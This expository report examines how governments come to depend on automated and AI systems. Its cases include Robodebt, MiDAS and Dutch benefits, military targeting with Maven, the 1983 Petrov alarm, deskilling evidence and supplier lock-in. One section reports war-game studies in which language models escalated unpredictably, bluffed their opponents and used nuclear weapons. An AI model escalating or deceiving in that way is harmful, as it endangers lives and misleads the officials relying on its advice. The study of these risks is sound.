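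From 2013 a statistical model gave each application a risk score to help choose whom to check, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that an official then reviewed the riskiest applications by hand but received no explanation of the score.

The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and offered each victim at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. The figures don't measure the model's error rate, because many of these parents came under suspicion in other ways, for example because they used a childcare agency that investigators distrusted.

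### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS, a system meant to replace an old mainframe, cut costs and catch more fraud. It compared claims with employers' records and, like Robodebt, could spread a worker's earnings evenly across weeks they had not worked. When it found a mismatch, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. Failing to answer within ten days could count as fraud. The agency then demanded the benefit back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

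The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made up to August 2015, and Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false. Michigan repaid about US$21 million. In 2022, after its supreme court allowed victims to sue for damages, the state agreed to a further US$20 million settlement.

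| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the rule | Officials, despite legal warnings | Parliament wrote the law, and the tax office and courts read it strictly; a model learned the risk scores | The agency and its contractors |
| What people had to prove | What they earned each fortnight, up to five years back | Every euro of their own contribution | That a mismatch was not fraud |
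| How long it ran | 2015 to 2019 | About 2005 to 2019 | 2013 to 2015 |
| Scale of the error | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | Roughly 40,000 recognised victims | About 44,000 false fraud findings |

### How much was the software's fault?

All three governments had decided to pursue welfare fraud and made citizens disprove the suspicions against them, choices a government can make without a computer. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Dutch politicians demanded tougher checks in 2013 after news reports about Bulgarian gangs claiming benefits.

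Robodebt's unlawful step was a policy decision, since staff in the 2015 trials, working without the online platform, also raised debts from the tax data when nobody replied. But staff could never have sent 20,000 notices a week, and the rushed platform added errors, such as counting one job twice because the employer's name appeared in two forms. In The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*, Bill Browne similarly argues that people decided on Robodebt and automated data-matching made it possible.

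In the Dutch case, the software probably caused less of the harm. Without the model, officials would have checked different families, perhaps with less discrimination, but anyone they caught making a small mistake would still have faced a ruinous bill.

Even in MiDAS, which looks like the clearest software failure, decisions that involved staff were wrong 44% of the time, compared with 85% for those the software made alone. That gap may overstate how much staff helped, because the agency may have sent them different kinds of case. Even if their involvement explains the whole gap, putting staff on all 62,784 cases would still have left about 27,600 false findings. Staff worked with the same questionnaires as the software and the same presumption that a mismatch meant fraud.

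Better software would not fix a policy that presumes guilt. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's new safeguards better protect individual rights but do little about the deeper reasons schemes like Robodebt arise.

### The case for fixed rules

Caseworkers can be unfair too. At the old Dutch grants office, they looked out of the window to see who came by car, which a program would not have done. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on similar agencies where the legal quality of decisions improved greatly once expert systems (programs that apply legal rules) fully supported them.

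Human decisions can vary enormously. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that a Colombian applicant in the Miami immigration court had an 88% chance of asylum before one judge and a 5% chance before another. Some judges may have had harder cases, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 83 percentage points. Discretion can also hide prejudice. In a 2009 experiment by Schram and colleagues, Florida welfare case managers read invented files. A record of an earlier penalty made them more likely to recommend a new one for a black client, but not for a white one.

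A fixed rule would remove such differences, but it would not suit every decision. An asylum claim often depends on whether the applicant's story is true, and no list of conditions can settle that. Rules work better where the facts are simple and someone reliable has recorded them.

In Denmark's income tax system, for example, employers and banks report what they have paid each person, the tax office's computers fill in the return, and the taxpayer corrects it if necessary. Kleven and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax office audited a random half of them. The researchers found almost no evasion on income that employers and others had reported, and a good deal on income that only the taxpayer had reported. They looked mainly for underpayment, so the study is weaker evidence about overpayment.

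Robodebt used much the same kind of employer data, which record earnings over a year. Income tax depends on annual earnings, but Australian benefits depend on fortnightly earnings. A fixed rule treats like cases alike only if the data include the differences that matter. Robodebt treated someone who earned A$26,000 steadily all year the same as someone who earned it all before claiming.

*Digital discretion*, a review of the research, suggests that moving discretion into software can strengthen democratic and ethical values while weakening professional and personal ones. That seems to fit the Danish tax system, where few people miss personal contact with an inspector. The loss matters more in a welfare office, where an applicant may need an official to notice that she can't read the form.

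### When the system follows no fixed rule

Robodebt's program followed fixed rules and could not use an explanation unless the form had a box for it. A language model can read a letter from a claimant whose employer has gone out of business and suggest bank statements instead of payslips. It could restore some of a front-line official's flexibility at a cost a large agency can afford. Browne points out that even an early version of ChatGPT could spot the flaw in Robodebt.

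An AI agent could go further and write to the employer for the missing payslips. Compliance officers used to do this, but Robodebt removed that step to save money. If an agent can do it cheaply for every file, the agency loses its main excuse for putting the burden of proof on the claimant. But the agency could also use the agent to send out demands faster.

It becomes harder to know who holds the discretion. The agency's staff write the model's instructions, but the company that trained it shaped how it weighs facts and may change that with an update. Two claimants in the same position may get different answers because one writes better, and the model may give different answers to the same claim. This brings back the inconsistency that fixed rules were meant to remove, and there is no longer a caseworker who can explain the decision.

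The Point gives an example from Tasmania, where a developer wanted special planning status for a luxury hotel. The state's Treasury questioned the number of jobs the developer promised. Planning officials said they had found the figure "reasonable" after using Microsoft's Copilot. As with other advice from a language model, there was no formula for outsiders to check.

Mistakes would also be harder to undo. Once Australia accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could search its records for every debt calculated that way and cancel them together. If a language model decides 100,000 claims and gets 2% wrong for many different reasons, no search will find those 2,000 people. The agency would have to re-examine the cases or wait for complaints. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission warned that more advanced AI could do even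 greater damage, and that investigators would find it harder to trace where and why it had failed.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms so independent experts could examine them. The government accepted the commission's recommendations at least in principle, but an opinion article in The New Daily (2026) says the promised legal framework and monitoring body still do not exist. It also describes newer Australian systems in which a reviewer can only send a case back for the system to assess again. Sending a case back makes sense if someone has corrected the data or the rule. If the system used a language model, the second answer might differ from the first for no reason that anyone could give the claimant.

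Publishing the rules would not be enough for a language model either, because its instructions don't determine its answers. The name-swapping test that AlgorithmWatch used on chatbots would work for benefit claims too, with claimants' surnames in place of politicians'. An agency could also use the model only to read the payslips and list the date and amount of each payment, and ordinary software could then apply the law fortnight by fortnight. The model might still misread a payslip, but the claimant could see the wrong figure and point to it.

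## How speed draws AI into military and crisis decisions

In a war or a nuclear crisis, officers may have only minutes to decide and no way to undo the result. A welfare agency, by comparison, can repay money it wrongly took, and most claimants can wait while someone rereads their file. Lack of time is a good reason for armed forces to use AI, but it can also make them dependent on it.

### How time runs out

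A commander can think only for as long as the other steps allow:

time to judge = time until the attack arrives − time to detect it − time to report it − time to carry out the order

Suppose enemy missiles would take 12 minutes to reach a naval base. The defenders need 2 minutes to detect them, 2 to report them and 3 to carry out an order, which leaves the commander 5 minutes to decide. If the enemy buys missiles that arrive in 8 minutes, she has only 1 minute. Software that cut detection and reporting to a single minute in total would give her 4.

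So far AI has helped her to think. But the enemy now faces a faster opponent and may speed up again. Once the defenders can't save any more time on the other steps, they have to save it on human review. They can shorten the review by giving an officer a recommendation to approve instead of evidence to weigh, or move it earlier by deciding in advance what the system may fire at. Air defences have worked partly like this for decades. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet after the system had classified them as missiles, killing three airmen.

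When both sides work at this pace, a force that switches its system off falls behind at once. It can now go only minutes without the system, but replacing it takes as long as before. A force can therefore become dependent on a system it has used for years just because a rival got faster.

### Why both sides speed up

Each side might prefer slower decisions and still speed up. In this table, higher numbers are better for the side concerned:

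| | B stays slow | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays slow** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A speeds up** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

A does better by speeding up whether B stays slow (4 instead of 3) or speeds up (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both speed up and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both stayed slow. The powers of 1914 similarly feared mobilising last.

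The result changes if a hasty mistake could start a war that neither side wants. Suppose that risk cuts the value of being the only fast side from 4 to 2.5. Each side then does best by staying slow, provided it is sure the other will too. Neither side can easily be sure, because satellite images show how many missile silos a country has but not how long its officers spend on a decision, and a software update could shorten that time overnight.

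The argument fits missile defence much better than most military work. An army planning a campaign over several months usually loses little by taking another day.

### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

In 1983, the Soviet Union brought one of its fastest warning systems into service to give its leaders more time. Its ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave about 15 minutes' warning. The new system's satellites could detect the launches themselves, which might extend the warning to 30 minutes, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*.

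Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the bunker near Moscow that checked the satellites' warnings. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, and Soviet leaders feared an American attack. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Forden and his co-authors think the satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana.

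Petrov judged in less than five minutes that the alarm was false. He believed that the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive attack, not five missiles, and he knew that the new system had flaws. Physics Today also reports that the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. But given the warning times above, real missiles would not have appeared on radar for about another ten minutes, so he could have learned very little from it when he decided. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) recounts that he could relax only when the missiles failed to arrive, about 23 minutes after the alarm.

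Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, though the alert may have gone to the general staff automatically. Chatham House says he reported it to his superiors as a false alarm. Both could be true if the general staff called him for an explanation. Petrov did not control any missiles. Chatham House notes that a different report could have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the chain of command for a launch order. Soviet leaders would still have had to give that order, and nobody knows whether they would have.

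His doubts made statistical sense. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any night was one in 100,000, and the system gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm would then be about 100 times more likely to be false than real. But if Soviet leaders had put the chance of an attack that night at one in 1,000, they would have judged the same alarm about as likely to be real as false.

Petrov's rule about small attacks would not have helped in every case. Sweeney notes that in 1979 computer errors at American headquarters produced a false warning of 2,200 Soviet missiles. The United States began to prepare its bombers before radar and satellite reports showed there was no attack. Independent evidence was the better safeguard in that case, and after 1983 the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the American missile fields from a different angle.

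An AI system might have compared more sources in the five minutes Petrov had. It might also have classified the false launches as real, because its training data would probably not have included a reflection that the satellite's designers had failed to anticipate. Petrov told the BBC that nobody would have criticised him for reporting an attack, and that he thought any of his fellow officers would have reported one.

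### What is known about military use in 2026

The US military's main AI platform for this kind of work is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It combines intelligence and other data for commanders and helps them choose and strike targets faster. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

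That is about 342 targets a day, or one every 4.2 minutes. Many teams worked at once, so each could have spent longer than that on a target. If 100 teams had shared the work around the clock, each would have had seven hours per target, while ten teams would have had 42 minutes.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that AI tools could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds", according to DefenseScoop. He added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances* quotes him saying his forces could identify and engage targets at "the speed of thought". In this war the United States was setting the pace, not trying to keep up with a faster enemy. It probably used some of the time it saved to strike more targets instead of studying each one for longer.

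The role of language models is less clear. The Pentagon's Emil Michael told reporters in September that Maven had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago". He said its users now had ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, as Vincent reported. His remarks confirm that Maven used Claude but don't explain what it was used for. Reuters' sources, most of them unnamed, said that Claude supported operations in Iran and that Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, according to Air Force Times.

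Even less is on the record about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that the military used Claude in the operation through Palantir. An unnamed official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about Claude's use in the raid in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing Claude's use in specific operations, and said only that the government used Claude for many kinds of intelligence work. Michael's alarm after the raid about losing the software suggests it played some part.

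None of these officials described a language model choosing a target. A model can summarise intercepted messages or search reports, and an analyst can then decide what matters. It comes closer to selecting targets when it ranks them. If a system ranks 1,000 possible targets and the staff only have time to examine the top 50, the commander approves or rejects each of those 50 but never considers the other 950. Jewish World Review quotes a military spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, saying that the tools do not "make targeting decisions". It also cites the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which thinks such systems leave only a "dangerously thin" line between recommending a strike and carrying it out.

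Both can be right, depending on how much of the evidence the commander sees. On 28 February a missile hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and reportedly killed 175 people. The *New York Times* reported that a preliminary inquiry pointed to American officers who had used outdated intelligence. That account does not attribute the strike to AI, but it shows the limits of a quick final check, because an officer can't tell from a set of coordinates that the information behind them is old.

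Maven has probably become harder to give up. Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). When the Pentagon ordered staff to stop using Claude, some went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel, an official told Reuters. That would hardly be fast enough at 342 targets a day. Joe Saunders, a contractor's chief executive, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Maven switched to other models in less than six months, but replacing one model inside Maven is a much smaller job than replacing Maven itself.

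### What crisis simulations have found

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models behaved in invented crises. In each simulation, one model played the leaders of all eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have been more cautious.

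Max Lamparth and colleagues added that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had models simulate the same teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and made markedly different choices when the scenario changed. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

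Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. They announced one move in public and chose the real one in private, so they could bluff. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

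The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level. Tactical weapons are meant for use on the battlefield, and strategic weapons against the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In the last column, GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because the simulated accident made an already extreme choice worse. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once. No model chose any of the eight options for concessions, even when losing.

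GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games (17%) and in all eight of its games with a deadline. It won none of its four open-ended games against other models, but six of the eight with a deadline. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. In two of the games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

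A game with no real stakes is weak evidence about what a government would do. The models played leaders, whereas a model used by a government would probably advise officials who could ignore it. West Point cadets, for example, rejected most of the wrong advice an AI gave them in an aircraft recognition test. People also take risks in war games that they might not take in life, and Payne's games had no human players for comparison. The table therefore does not measure the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike.

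The games are better evidence of how much a model's advice can vary. An official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have thought it cautious, and might have trusted it most in a crisis with a deadline, where it behaved differently. Before buying a model, a defence ministry could test it in the same crisis with and without a deadline. It could also check whether the model's advice ever includes a concession, since a minister with five minutes to decide may consider only the options in that advice. To learn how such advice affects decisions, researchers would need to give it to experienced officers and vary how long they have to decide.

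### What the United States and China said in November 2026

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent also said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

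China's written account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions, and it presents this as Xi's view rather than a joint agreement. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

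The two governments had put more in writing in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI, a communication channel for AI incidents, and a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was narrower than Bessent's, but the White House included it in its written account of the meeting.

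Bessent's two versions differ widely in scope. "Any military decisions" would cover each of 13,000 strikes, while a rule about launching major operations might require one human decision at the start of a war. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because an officer who approves every recommendation in four seconds is involved but has little control.

If an officer has only minutes to decide, control depends largely on what her government arranged beforehand. She needs some evidence from outside the system she is checking, and enough training to know how that system fails. If she runs out of time, the weapons should stay unused. She must also be able to say no without ruining her career. Petrov believed that the officials who investigated him tried to make him a scapegoat for the faulty system.

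These conditions would be too strict for a ship with seconds to stop an incoming missile. People can control the ship's defensive system mainly by limiting in advance where it may fire and at what, and by switching it off when civilian aircraft are near. The case for accepting such limited control is much weaker for a nuclear strike on a city.

Governments can also give their officers more time. A country whose missile submarines would survive a first strike can wait to see whether an alarm is real, because it could still retaliate after an attack. The crisis memorandum could also help if it let an officer's superiors call the other side and ask what had happened.

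## How governments lose the skills to work without AI

Officials need to know when a machine is likely to be wrong. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, for example, doubted a missile alarm in 1983 partly because he knew that the new warning system had flaws. Many officials learn when to doubt a machine by doing the work themselves. If software does that work for long enough, an agency can be left with no one who has ever done it.

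### From routine work to lost knowledge

A benefits agency might have 20 officers who each decide 1,000 claims a year, of which 950 are simple and 50 are hard. The agency buys an AI tool that decides the simple ones. At first it loses little skill, because its officers have decided thousands of such claims and can often tell when a result looks odd. But new recruits see only the tool's answers to simple claims. Over the next ten years most of the experienced officers retire, and the agency doesn't replace them because the tool has cut the workload. When the law changes, nobody updates the manual for deciding claims by hand. Then the tool misapplies a new rule to thousands of claims, and nobody left at the agency knows the rules well enough to notice.

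By now the agency has four officers, who share the 1,000 hard claims. If the tool stops working, they will have to decide all 20,000 claims, but at the old pace they can decide only 4,000 a year, even if they remember everything. The agency would have to hire and train 16 more people, so its replacement time has grown from days to perhaps a year.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers often automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Operators then have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs the most skill, and they have had less practice than before. They also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes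 came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to develop that feel.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, judging those decisions is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" for the operator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

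In 1983, former manual operators still monitored automated plants, and Bainbridge warned that later generations of operators would lack their skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same argument to AI agents, whose users may never learn enough about a task to take it over.

The comparison with office work has limits. A plant operator may have to act within seconds, while a benefits officer can usually look up the law. The four officers in the example also get more practice at hard claims than before, because each handles 250 a year instead of 50. Bainbridge's argument applies better when the tool fails on simple claims, and to recruits, who have to start with the hard ones.

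### Evidence from doctors

The best direct evidence that professionals lose skill by using AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, doctors had it on some days and not on others.

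The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

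But the patients had changed too. The second group was slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and included more men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which could greatly affect the results.

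*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell by a statistically significant amount. But the average number of adenomas fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is close to the proportional fall in the main result, so this objection does little to undermine the finding. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, which stayed at about 0.06 per examination, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

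A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
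| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop in performance may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. That seems plausible, because doctors with an average of 28 years' experience are unlikely to lose their skills in three months. They may have looked less carefully. Neither study followed doctors who had trained with AI from the start, who would be the closest match to the agency's recruits.

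### Evidence from offices and training

There is less evidence from office work, but one case closely resembles the benefits agency. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studied a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years, its accountants had used software to track how clients' buildings and machines lost value, which is difficult because accounting and tax rules differ. When the firm dropped the software to simplify its IT, the accountants found that they had forgotten how to do the work by hand and had to relearn it on the job.

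The study is based on interviews with 16 people, so it can't measure how much skill they lost, but it shows how such a loss can stay hidden. Esko Penttinen told Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI*, that the software had been "too perfect", and the firm discovered the problem only because its managers removed the software.

Recently learned skills can fade much faster than that. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites an analysis of 53 studies, which found that people who had not used a skill for a year performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than just after training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of the group did just after training. Skills that depend on thinking and accuracy faded faster than physical ones.

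Using AI may sometimes build skills instead of eroding them. In *The Economics of Generative AI*, Brynjolfsson and Li (2024) studied 5,179 agents at a customer support company, about 1,300 of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies. When the assistant went down, its users still did better than agents who had never had it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. But the outages were only occasional, and the agents had kept practising by choosing and adapting replies themselves.

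How people use an AI assistant seems to matter a great deal to how well they work without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, these participants solved 57% of the remaining problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had the assistant. More weak participants had dropped out of the group without AI, which probably widened the gap. The second experiment fixed this problem, and the scores were closer, at 71% and 77%. Participants who had mostly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, almost the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so these two groups may have differed in other ways.

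These sessions lasted about 15 minutes and had nothing at stake, so we can infer little from them about a career. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a trial with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised participants' scores when they later worked without it, mainly among those who had asked it to explain things. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. An agency whose recruits ask the tool why a claim fails may end up with better officers than before, but recruits with a long queue of claims have a strong incentive to ask only for the answer.

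Managers may not see how much of their staff's performance depends on AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with optional AI help and then without any. Those who used the AI scored higher with it than they later did alone. An agency that measures its staff only while they have the tool could likewise overestimate how well they would work without it.

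### Who builds government AI

Some agencies never had the skills in the first place. Just over 1,600 of the AI uses the American government listed for 2025 included details of who developed them. Brookings found that contractors were involved in developing 72% of those in full operation, and agencies built 28% alone. Among projects still in development, the split was about even. Agencies may be getting better at building their own tools, or they may be able to make a prototype but need a contractor to turn it into a working system. Most entries didn't include details of the developer, so the true share could be quite different.

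To use contractors without depending on them, an agency needs staff who can judge their work. The federal government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, and just under 3% of the adverts mentioned AI. The share had reached about 8% by 2024, with 318 adverts that year. Brookings counted only 160 adverts for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and April 2026. The staff cuts of early 2025 may also have removed some of the newest experts, because agencies can dismiss recent recruits more easily. The advert figures probably understate the government's expertise, since an advert for a data scientist may not mention AI and existing staff can learn AI skills.

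The General Services Administration seems to have made most of its staff cuts before automating the work. The Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* reports that the agency had cut nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024 when it announced in April that it planned to automate a million work hours a year. That is the work of about 500 full-time employees, at about 2,000 hours each. The agency had roughly 12,000 employees before the cuts, so the automation would make up for only about a tenth of those who left. People who leave before their jobs are automated can't explain the work to those designing the automation or check the results.

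Britain had a related problem after 2011, when the government began to break up its giant IT contracts and departments had to coordinate dozens of smaller suppliers themselves. Chad Bond of Zaizi, one of those suppliers, said in *A Decade After Breaking Up Big IT* (Horton, 2025) that the government never built up the technical and commercial staff to do this. Bond has an interest in saying so, because his company sells such expertise. He also said the model works when departments have the skills to manage it, and praised the National Crime Agency, which used small specialist firms to cut its development cycles from 8–16 months to two or three weeks.

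### A tax system from the 1960s

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individuals' tax accounts in a computer system called the Individual Master File, which dates from the early 1960s. Much of its code is in assembly language, which sets out a computer's work in very small steps and which few programmers now learn. Congress has changed the tax rules many times since then, and programmers have had to fit the changes into the old code.

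The IRS has been trying to replace the system since the 1980s. Its first big modernisation programme had cost more than $3 billion by 1997, when Arthur Gross, the official in charge of the agency's computers, admitted that the new systems "do not work in the real world". A second replacement began with the simplest returns in 2004 and eventually handled about 40 million a year, but the IRS dropped it for a third. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the IRS had suspended important parts of the third to work on other priorities and no longer had a date for finishing it.

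The IRS depends on the file because replacing it has taken decades and the government could not go without it for a single filing season. When a hardware fault took IRS systems offline on the last day for filing in April 2018, taxpayers got one extra day. The old code still works, which is one reason it has lasted so long, but finding people to maintain such systems is harder. The GAO reported in 2016 that the Social Security Administration had rehired retired employees to maintain its old programs.

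AI has made part of this problem much easier to solve. AI agents can now translate very large programs into a modern language in weeks or months. They can also explain old code to programmers who never learned its language, so a government no longer needs a team of retired experts to read its own software.

But the IRS would still have to check whether the new program was right. It could run both versions on last year's returns and compare the results. If they disagreed on 0.1% of 150 million returns, the IRS would have 150,000 differences to explain. AI could sort these by cause, which might leave a few hundred questions for people who know tax law. Some differences would be translation errors, but others might be mistakes the IRS had been making for years. If nobody at the IRS then studied the new code, its staff would understand the new program no better than the old one.

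### Which skills a state can afford to lose

Every useful tool makes some skills unnecessary, and keeping up all those skills would waste time that staff could spend learning something else. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept this, and give the example of drivers who no longer need to change gear by hand. Going back to manual work can also bring back human mistakes, such as the many false fraud findings that Michigan's staff helped make.

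Losing a skill matters when the state must be able to check the work or resume it. The US Census Bureau could safely lose the ability to count millions of forms by hand once it had Hollerith's machines, but it still needed people who knew enough about the machines to replace them. Penttinen warns that it is hard to know in advance which skills will matter, because changed circumstances may call for a skill that looks useless today.

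Checking the tool's decisions takes far fewer people than being ready to resume the work by hand. If the benefits agency's officers decided 400 randomly chosen simple claims a year without seeing the tool's answers, this would take less than half of one officer's working year. If the tool got 2% of claims wrong, they would find about eight mistakes, and recruits could practise on simple claims. To be able to resume the whole service by hand, the agency would have to keep 16 extra officers who would otherwise have little to do. It might do better to keep a second system ready instead, provided the same fault could not stop both.

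## What suppliers and foreign governments can do to a dependent state

An agency with no second system ready is also in a weak position when its supplier asks for more money. Suppose a rival would do the same job for $10 million a year, but moving to it would cost $30 million in data transfer, security checks and retraining. Over a three-year contract the rival would cost $60 million in all, or $20 million a year:

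highest price before leaving pays = rival's yearly price + switching cost ÷ years of the contract

The present supplier can therefore charge up to $20 million a year, twice the rival's price. This is called *lock-in*, where the cost of switching keeps a customer with its present supplier even on worse terms. If the agency had kept its data in a standard format and could switch for $6 million, the most the supplier could charge would be $12 million a year.

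Agencies have the most bargaining power before they sign, and suppliers often offer large discounts at that point because they expect to keep the customer. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to provide Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1. Such an offer carries little risk if an agency could easily leave afterwards, but otherwise the agency should treat the renewal price as part of the deal.

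Lock-in is about how much it would cost a state to replace a system, while dependence is about how long the state could wait for the replacement. A ministry may face an enormous bill for replacing its payroll software but have years in which to do it. A missile warning system might be cheap to replace, but a country may not be able to go a single night without it.

### Four kinds of leverage

| Leverage | What the supplier can do | What protects the customer |
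|---|---|---|
| Price | Charge more at renewal | Low switching costs |
| Terms of use | Forbid some uses or add conditions | Rivals with looser terms |
| Changes to the model | Replace a version with one that behaves differently | Its own tests, and a right to keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | Stop the service | Long notice, and a substitute |

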